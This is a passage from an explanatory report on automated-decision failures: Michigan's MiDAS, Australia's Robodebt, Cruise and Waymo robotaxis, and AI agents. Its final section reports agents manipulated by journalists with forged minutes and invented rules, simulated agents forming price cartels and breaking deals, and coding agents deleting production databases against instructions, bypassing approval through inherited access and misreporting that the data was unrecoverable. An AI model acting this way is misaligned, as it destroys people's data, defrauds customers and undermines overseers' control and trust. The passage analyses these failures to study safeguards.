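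The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell* reports that an inspector later found that the NACC's commissioner had committed misconduct by not fully withdrawing from that decision. The investigation began in April 2025. In March 2026, the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that in 2015 Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department during the preparation of a Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC cleared the other four and referred nobody for criminal charges.

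### Whether the false debts were unintended

Officials in both places wanted their systems to find debts and collect money with little or no human checking. There is no evidence that anybody wanted the debts to be false, so the false debts were unintended in the weakest sense of the word. But people can expect a result they don't want, and these results were much easier to predict than the price of *The Making of a Fly*. Each bookseller knew only one of the two rules that produced the spiral, while the officials who adopted income averaging knew the whole rule and could have worked out the false debt of A$5,850 by hand.

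They also had warnings. Michigan's consultant had advised against leaving decisions entirely to the computer, and had suggested telling people that the questionnaire was not voluntary. The agency's new form instead dropped an existing warning that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud. In Australia, the Ombudsman was investigating Robodebt by early 2017. The scheme continued into 2019, although the head of the department that ran it had raised concerns about its lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer in 2018, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

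The former prime minister Scott Morrison started the scheme as social services minister. The NACC attributed his failure to realise that he had received misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Some of the people who approved the scheme may therefore not have foreseen the false debts. It is harder to believe this of everyone who ran it, especially after 2017. The corruption findings do not settle what the officials knew, because someone could mislead an investigator without knowing how many debts were false. Still, Scott and Yampolskiy use "negligent" for failures that nobody foresaw but somebody could have, and that word is probably too mild for at least some of the officials.

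### Faulty software or faulty policy

MiDAS was arguably a software failure. It sent notices to people who could not have read them, and it had no way to record an honest mistake. According to Government Technology, CSG reported in 2014 that old cases were harder to handle partly because of "converted data", or records transferred from the previous system. The transfer itself may therefore have caused some mismatches. Findings made by computer alone also failed almost twice as often as those that investigators had handled.

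Automation also made the scale possible. MiDAS decided 40,195 cases on its own over 22 months, or about 60 a day, usually at night. An employee who had to telephone each claimant before accusing them of fraud would have made far fewer accusations, and might have started to doubt them after hearing so many good explanations.

But correcting the code would not have saved most of the people accused. FAST Enterprises, the company that built the system, programmed the logic trees, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled their content. The agency set the rule that silence proved fraud. The policy was even more clearly at fault in Robodebt, where the woman's debt would have been just as false and unlawful if a clerk had averaged her income by hand.

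I think policy and law caused the false debts, and software greatly increased their number. This affects who should fix the problem, because a software company can repair a broken address field, but only the agency or the legislature can decide what counts as proof that somebody owes money. TRT World described Robodebt as a "faulty automated algorithm", which blames the software even though it did what officials had asked of it.

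### Why the errors lasted for years

The Amazon pricing spiral lasted for weeks, or perhaps less, whereas MiDAS decided fraud cases alone for 22 months and Robodebt ran for about three years. The two schemes lasted longer mainly because they reversed the burden of proof. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but under these schemes the debt stood unless the accused person could disprove it, which sometimes required years-old payslips from an employer that might have closed.

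An agency can reasonably ask people about their earnings, because they may be the only ones who still have the records. But treating a missing answer as evidence is a mistake, because the system can't distinguish someone who has moved house from someone with something to hide. It also hides the agency's errors, since a wrong accusation that nobody answers is counted as a confirmed case of fraud.

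Shoppers could ignore the $23 million book and buy a used copy, but someone whose tax refund is at stake can't ignore a false debt, and may find it cheaper to pay it than to fight it. In Michigan, 62,784 cases were not appealed and appeals resolved only 4,955, about 7% of the combined total. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the queue for hearings peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started. It also quotes a complaint that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to see their cases dismissed. Those dismissals did nothing for other people accused by the same method.

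Each person accused saw only their own case and had no way of knowing that thousands of others had received the same kind of letter. A letter demanding A$3,000 is plausible, and the person who opens it may assume that they made a mistake. The price of the book, by contrast, was on a public page where anyone could see that it was absurd. Agencies also seldom disclose their automated decisions, which makes the pattern harder to notice. IDM reports that in an October 2025 review, only four of 23 Australian agencies with the power to use automated decisions said publicly that they did.

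Only the agencies could see all the cases, and the results may have looked like success to them. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS launched two years into that period, so it cannot explain all of the growth, but the increase gave the state little reason to doubt the system's findings.

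A small random check would have exposed the problem. Sampling is unlikely to catch one wrong price among 10,000, but it works well for discovering that most of a system's decisions are wrong. If the Michigan agency had picked 20 of the computer's findings at random and investigated them from the beginning, it could have expected to reverse about 17. The investigators would have needed to contact the claimants and employers, because relying on an unanswered questionnaire would have produced the same finding again.

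### MiDAS and Robodebt under the four descriptors

| Descriptor | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | Mainly the goal and authority given; also the deployment, since notices went to unused accounts and old addresses | The goal and authority given |
| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it, and some officials may have expected it | Some officials probably expected it and went ahead; some ministers may not have foreseen it |
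| When introduced and when shown | Rules in use from October 2013; shown in the first successful appeals, and publicly by 2015 | Designed in 2015; shown by early 2017, when the Ombudsman was investigating |
| How preventable | Trivially, by the agency, if it had not treated silence and averaged wages as proof | Trivially, by the government, if it had not treated averaged income as proof |

Changing the rules would have been trivial but politically difficult. Without averaging, Centrelink would have needed each person's actual fortnightly earnings, and many of the expected debts would have disappeared. The government would then have had to give up part of the A$1.5 billion it hoped to recover, or pay staff to look for debts that people really owed.

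## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, October 2023: a safety manoeuvre that injured a pedestrian

The false debts in Michigan and Australia remained in place for months or years, which left time for somebody to reverse them. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Less than nine seconds passed between the impact and the final stop.

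The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, on how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex on the crash. Cruise hired both. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the published annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Findings that favour Cruise therefore call for more caution than the finding that its software caused the dragging.

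### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove across the intersection. A pedestrian was crossing the road on the far side against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Exponent reconstructed what followed from the robotaxi's cameras and sensors, counting from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

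| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
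| 1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and orders an immediate stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit her too. That driver would have had 2.9 seconds but needed at least 3.1, because drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and stopping would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds.

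Software can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi had been tracking both her and the Nissan, but its software did not allow for a collision between them when it planned its path. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 seconds, unless the software would have needed most of that time to predict where she might land.

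### Why the car moved again

After a collision, a driverless car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop away from traffic. This rule is generally sensible because a car stopped in a busy lane may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and there may be nobody inside who can move it. A careful human driver would also pull over after a minor collision.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), whether its cars pulled over after a collision depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact came, and how severe it seemed. The location matters because a person hit by the front of a car may be underneath it, while a person hit by the side is probably beside it and would be left behind if the car drove slowly forward.

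On 2 October the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The robotaxi tracked nearby objects with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Just before contact, the relevant lidar sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. Using this poor tracking information, the software placed the impact at the car's side. It therefore selected an "outermost lane stop", a move to the lane nearest the roadside, instead of an emergency stop.

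The software was also no longer classifying her as a pedestrian. Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision, because Cruise's rules set the same response for a pedestrian as for anything else that wasn't a vehicle.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even an outermost lane stop should have kept it where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop and drove on. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It says a correct map alone might have prevented the dragging.

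The software ordered the final stop because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a fault in the car, and not because it recognised a person. One camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Quinn Emanuel reports that without such a fault, Cruise's cars would look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet or a full block, so the robotaxi might have dragged her five times as far.

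Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Even a driver who doesn't know where the person is has enough reason to stay put if the person might be under the car, because dragging somebody is far worse than blocking a lane until help arrives. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is less than one in 1,000. A pedestrian's disappearance from view just before an impact ought to raise the chance well above that.

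### What the remote staff could see and do

Cruise had a Remote Assistance team in Arizona, which received the first report of any crash. Its staff could not have approved or refused the second movement, because the car paused for only about a twentieth of a second beforehand. Once the car moved again, they would have had about seven seconds to realise what was happening and stop it.

Within seconds of the collision, the Cruise car generated a video recording for the remote operators. A Cruise employee later interviewed some of them. According to the employee's notes, one saw the pedestrian hit the car and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator, so it is uncertain how much they understood at the time. When the emergency services arrived, they repeatedly told the remote staff to keep the car parked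 and power it down. Remote oversight helped the rescue but came too late to prevent the dragging.

Cruise could also have learned what had happened from the team's data. At 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, a Cruise director used it to work out that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. Until then, managers had focused on news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan.

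### What Cruise told its regulators

The software failed during the incident, but people at Cruise were responsible for what happened afterwards. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including senior managers and some of the staff who briefed officials that day.

Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions. Before a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, a company lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". In the meeting, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had probably spoiled the video in three of that day's meetings.

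A bad connection can't explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The second, a week later, repeated the same account and said there was nothing to update. Only the third, which the chief legal officer reviewed at GM's urging, described the dragging. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, even after senior members of the team knew otherwise.

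Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, so its conclusion about intent rests mainly on Cruise's documents and the recollections of people who worked for the company.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that it had learned of this from another agency. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet two days later. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 cars, with an update that would have kept the car still after the 2 October collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to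 Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise's financial penalties, all in 2024, were for its disclosures about the crash, not for its software. Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report.

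On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to stop the fleet until they had a software fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving with the fault for another three weeks.

Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles (Insurance Journal, 2023). This was rare for Cruise, which had driven just over five million miles in all. But at that rate, a fleet that drove two million miles a week, as Waymo's did by October 2025, would have one every five to 50 weeks.

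### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, passing near students who were getting off.

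As with Cruise, the cause was a reasonable rule acting on a wrong classification. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. As at Knight Capital, an update made an old function dangerous. According to Waymo, the rule caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

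Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by the time it wrote to Waymo, five of them after the company had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the count at 23 by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine came before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause.

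One later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Unlike Cruise's remote staff, who were too late to correct the software, Waymo's agent had time to answer and overruled a correct decision.

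In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a weaker source than the regulators' documents.

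Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). That figure means little unless we know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a simpler safeguard, keeping its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. It has accepted similar limits for other faults. In spring 2026, it tightened its weather restrictions because its cars could slow for a flooded lane without stopping, a fault described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Waymo attributed some of those cases to software that gave too much priority to avoiding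 other hazards. A ban during school bus hours would have reduced Waymo's rides at busy times of day, but it would have worked whether the fault lay in the software or in a remote agent's answer.

### The robotaxis under the four descriptors

| Descriptor | Cruise, 2 October 2023 | Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | One component, the collision-detection software; a map error contributed | One component, the driving software; in at least one later case, the deployment, through a remote agent's wrong answer |
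| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it; after the crash, managers knew of the risk and kept the fleet running | Somebody could have foreseen it; after the fix, Waymo knew that violations were continuing |
| When introduced and when shown | In software dating from October 2021; shown on 2 October 2023 | Release of 20 August 2025; shown by 22 September 2025 |
| How preventable | The first impact: with great difficulty, if at all. The dragging: with some difficulty, by Cruise | The software fault: with some difficulty, by Waymo. The later violations: trivially, by not driving during school bus hours |

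Cruise's fault could also go under "the goal and authority given", since the software had permission to move the car after hitting somebody. The company responded by improving the collision detection, which makes a wrong classification less likely but still lets the car move when one occurs. A stricter rule would have kept the car still after any collision with something other than a vehicle, until a person had checked underneath. The software already distinguished vehicles from other objects, so the rule would have worked on 2 October even though the software wrongly detected a side impact and had a faulty map. But it would also have left some cars blocking lanes after hitting something as minor as a traffic cone.

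## AI agents that act on a goal: deleted databases and a shop that gave its stock away

After hitting a pedestrian, a Cruise robotaxi could stop at once or pull over, and engineers had decided in advance which collisions called for which response. People who use an AI agent, a system built on a language model, instead set a goal and let the agent choose its own steps.

### How an agent differs from a fixed rule

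An agent works in a loop. Software gives a language model a goal, a set of tools and a record of what has happened. The model writes the next action, such as searching the web, sending a message or running a command. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the record and gives the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or somebody stops it.

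Bordeebook's program set its price at a fixed multiple of profnath's, so anyone who knew the rule could calculate its next price. An agent's next price can depend on every message in its record, including unrelated remarks from customers, so it can't be calculated with a fixed multiplier. Two runs with the same goal can also end differently, so people who test agents usually repeat a run several times and report the average.

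The loop can also make mistakes persist, because the agent's earlier output is part of its next input. A wrong assumption in step 3 may still affect step 30.

### The office shop that sold at a loss

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had an agent set prices, as the booksellers' programs did, and do the rest of a shopkeeper's work. *Project Vend* describes the small shop that the agent ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

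Under its instructions, the agent had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout.

Customers soon found they could talk the prices down. The agent handed out discount codes, reduced prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

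A 25% discount leaves a profit only if the full price is more than a third above cost. If a can of drink costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.50, the discounted price is about $1.88 and the shop loses about 12 cents on each one. The agent also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Anthropic reports that the shop's steepest loss came from buying many of these cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

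The agent also missed easy profits. Somebody offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

The two booksellers' programs ignored customers, whereas the agent was influenced too much by customers who wanted to pay less. Applying Bordeebook's 27% markup to the cost of each one would have prevented the losses on the cubes. But a program that only applied a fixed markup couldn't have found a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk, as the agent did when an employee asked for it.

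Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests, which often cost a shop money.

### More tools and a second agent

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the company changed the shop and opened others in New York and London. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, collect payment before placing an order, and track customers and deliveries in a database. It still had to ask a person before buying anything.

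Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. The model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much each contributed.

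Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the second agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. It turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite the second agent.

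Both agents ran on the same model, which probably explains why the second was a weak check on the first. A checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The first agent also tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and a person had to point out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

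### A newsroom tries to get free goods

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let the agent run a machine in its newsroom for three weeks. In an article that To Vima republished, the columnist Joanna Stern describes how her colleagues got nearly everything for free. Anthropic had invited them to look for weaknesses.

The trial began with the older model, Sonnet 3.7, and a few customers, and the agent followed its rules. Then Stern opened the chat channel to nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the agent it had broken that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish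 and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, though Stern's team returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the chief executive agent, which ended the free offer. For a while the shop refused requests for lower prices. Then the journalist with the Soviet story produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

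Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had accumulated too many messages to keep track of its goals. That may explain why the Soviet story slowly succeeded, but the false rule and the forged minutes didn't depend on a long message history. They worked because the agent could not tell who had the authority to change its instructions. A new human shopkeeper might also believe forged minutes, but would probably call someone to check before giving away the stock.

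At first a person approved every order, and later the agent could spend up to $80 by itself, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit did not hold. A limit on each order also doesn't limit total spending, since 13 orders of $80 come to $1,040, and it doesn't stop the agent from giving away a $3 drink.

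A minimum price would have kept the shop from giving its stock away if the checkout had refused to sell below cost. The chief executive agent had a rule against margins below 50%, but the rule was part of its instructions, and forged minutes could override it. If only a person could edit the minimum price, no document shown to the agent could have changed it.

### Price agreements in a simulated shop

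Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year, and its main score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Some of these agents agreed on prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations with the next model, Claude Fable 5, compared with 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8.

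The difference is weaker evidence than it looks because there were so few runs. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that the extra emails did not fully explain the result, because the share of Fable 5's emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice the other model's.

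In July 2026, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in competition with one another. The three models, each from a different company, were all buying drinks at $1.50. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine, and equal prices split the customers evenly. At $2.15, each agent makes 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per customer. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it makes 64 cents on every customer, almost triple its previous profit, until the others respond.

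Profnath's program also undercut its rival slightly, by 0.17%, but it undercut whatever price the rival had set, while Sol negotiated a high price before undercutting it. These agents made an explicit agreement, which competition law would forbid between human sellers, whereas the language models in the earlier pricing experiments could only react to each other's prices.

News reports differ on which model won the simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a shop alone, and says Sol won the competition with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. TechFeed is probably right, because the solo test averages five runs, which fits its account of the figure.

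TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. The test scores agents only on their final bank balance, and its instructions reportedly tell them to do whatever it takes to maximise it. A cartel would be a foreseeable result if a business gave an agent the same goal. The agent in the office shop was also meant to make a profit, yet it gave things away, so knowing the goal was not enough to predict whether an agent would pursue profit too aggressively or not enough.

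### Three agents that deleted working systems

A shop that gives away its stock loses money gradually, and somebody can change the prices back, but agents that write software can do far more damage with one command. Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which an agent deleted something people were using.

In July 2025, company founder Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, which lets customers create programs by describing them. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. But the agent could still run commands on the company's live production database, and it deleted that database. Lemkin learned of this only afterwards. He later said he had restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

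In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's own coding agent. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to a live system, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that approval. It deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it. One AWS service was unavailable in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues say that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

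Amazon has publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access, rather than the AI. The two accounts agree on most of what happened. The agent needed that access to bypass the approval, but the access did not require it to delete anything, and an engineer sent to fix one bug would probably have tried something smaller first. Unlike Knight Capital with its 2012 update, Amazon had a check by a second person, but it did not stop the agent.

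OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, a short record with an AI-written summary, attributes several other outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. It does not mention Kiro, and a person accepting and installing AI-generated code is a different problem from an agent making the change itself.

The third case, in 2026, was the fastest. The company PocketOS had given an agent in the programming tool Cursor a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes normally do no harm. The agent used an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. The token was issued for managing web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and every backup stored at the same level. Restoring the data would have required a copy stored elsewhere.

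The Replit and Cursor agents both later wrote what looked like confessions. Cursor's wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", and Replit's wrote that it had acted without permission. These statements accurately describe what happened but are poor evidence of why it happened. A language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation from the same record everyone else can read. The claim that Replit's data could not be recovered also came from the agent.

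### Limits that an agent cannot talk its way past

The Replit case shows that a typed prohibition is a weak safeguard. Wang and colleagues describe it as a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions and can override. A repricer with a $500 maximum never sets a higher price, whatever else its owner has typed. To get the same certainty, the founder would have needed to remove the agent's permission to change the database.

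Stopping an agent that has already started can be just as hard. A Meta employee who worked on AI safety watched an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for running agents, begin deleting her emails. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but had to get to her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Shutting down the program did not depend on the model, which was both receiving her messages and choosing the deletions.

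Asking a person to approve every step is safer, but that person could soon start approving steps without checking them, like the bookshop manager with her 10,000 prices. Asking only about deletions would leave almost nothing to check. But this works only if deletions can be recognised in advance, and the PocketOS key had powers that nobody would have guessed from its purpose.

Limiting what the key can do and keeping a backup that needs a different key is more reliable. The database can also hold deleted data for a day before erasing it. That usually gives people enough time to react, which nine seconds does not, and it costs little more than the storage. The delay would not have prevented Amazon's outage, because a deleted system stops working at once even if its data survive.

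### What 695 incidents show

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether failures change as agents do more by themselves. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched these for products and words associated with agents and found 979 matches. They then removed duplicates and incidents that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no interaction with people, which left 695.

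Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, as long as the system perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goal. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in every action the system took. The other 242 were high autonomy, meaning the system led and the user only delegated, approved or watched.

They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could have more than one. The percentages below are worked out from their counts:

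| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| People can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| It does more than the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
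| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People see the problem too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can undo or repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Its behaviour drifts over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| It keeps or extends authority given for something else | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
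| People become unhealthily dependent on it | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 failure modes occur at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its kind. A chatbot that exceeds its instructions might alter a photograph too much, while an agent might buy something. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas a version that could only search would have given him a list.

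The finding is less surprising than it sounds. Wang and colleagues built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the other cases needed no new ones. The categories are also so broad that "Too late to stop it" covers both the nine-second deletion and a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final.

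The biggest contrast in the table is in that same row. People saw the problem too late in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and only 1% of the others, as one would expect if more autonomous agents finish more work before a person looks. But systems exceeded their instructions equally often, in 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy.

Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions from such differences. The counts, like the AI Incident Database's own totals, depend on what gets reported, and journalists favour severe harm and well-known consumer products. The incidents also span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

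The collection is incomplete even for public records. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 228 incidents, a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the missing incidents affect the counts more than the list of categories.

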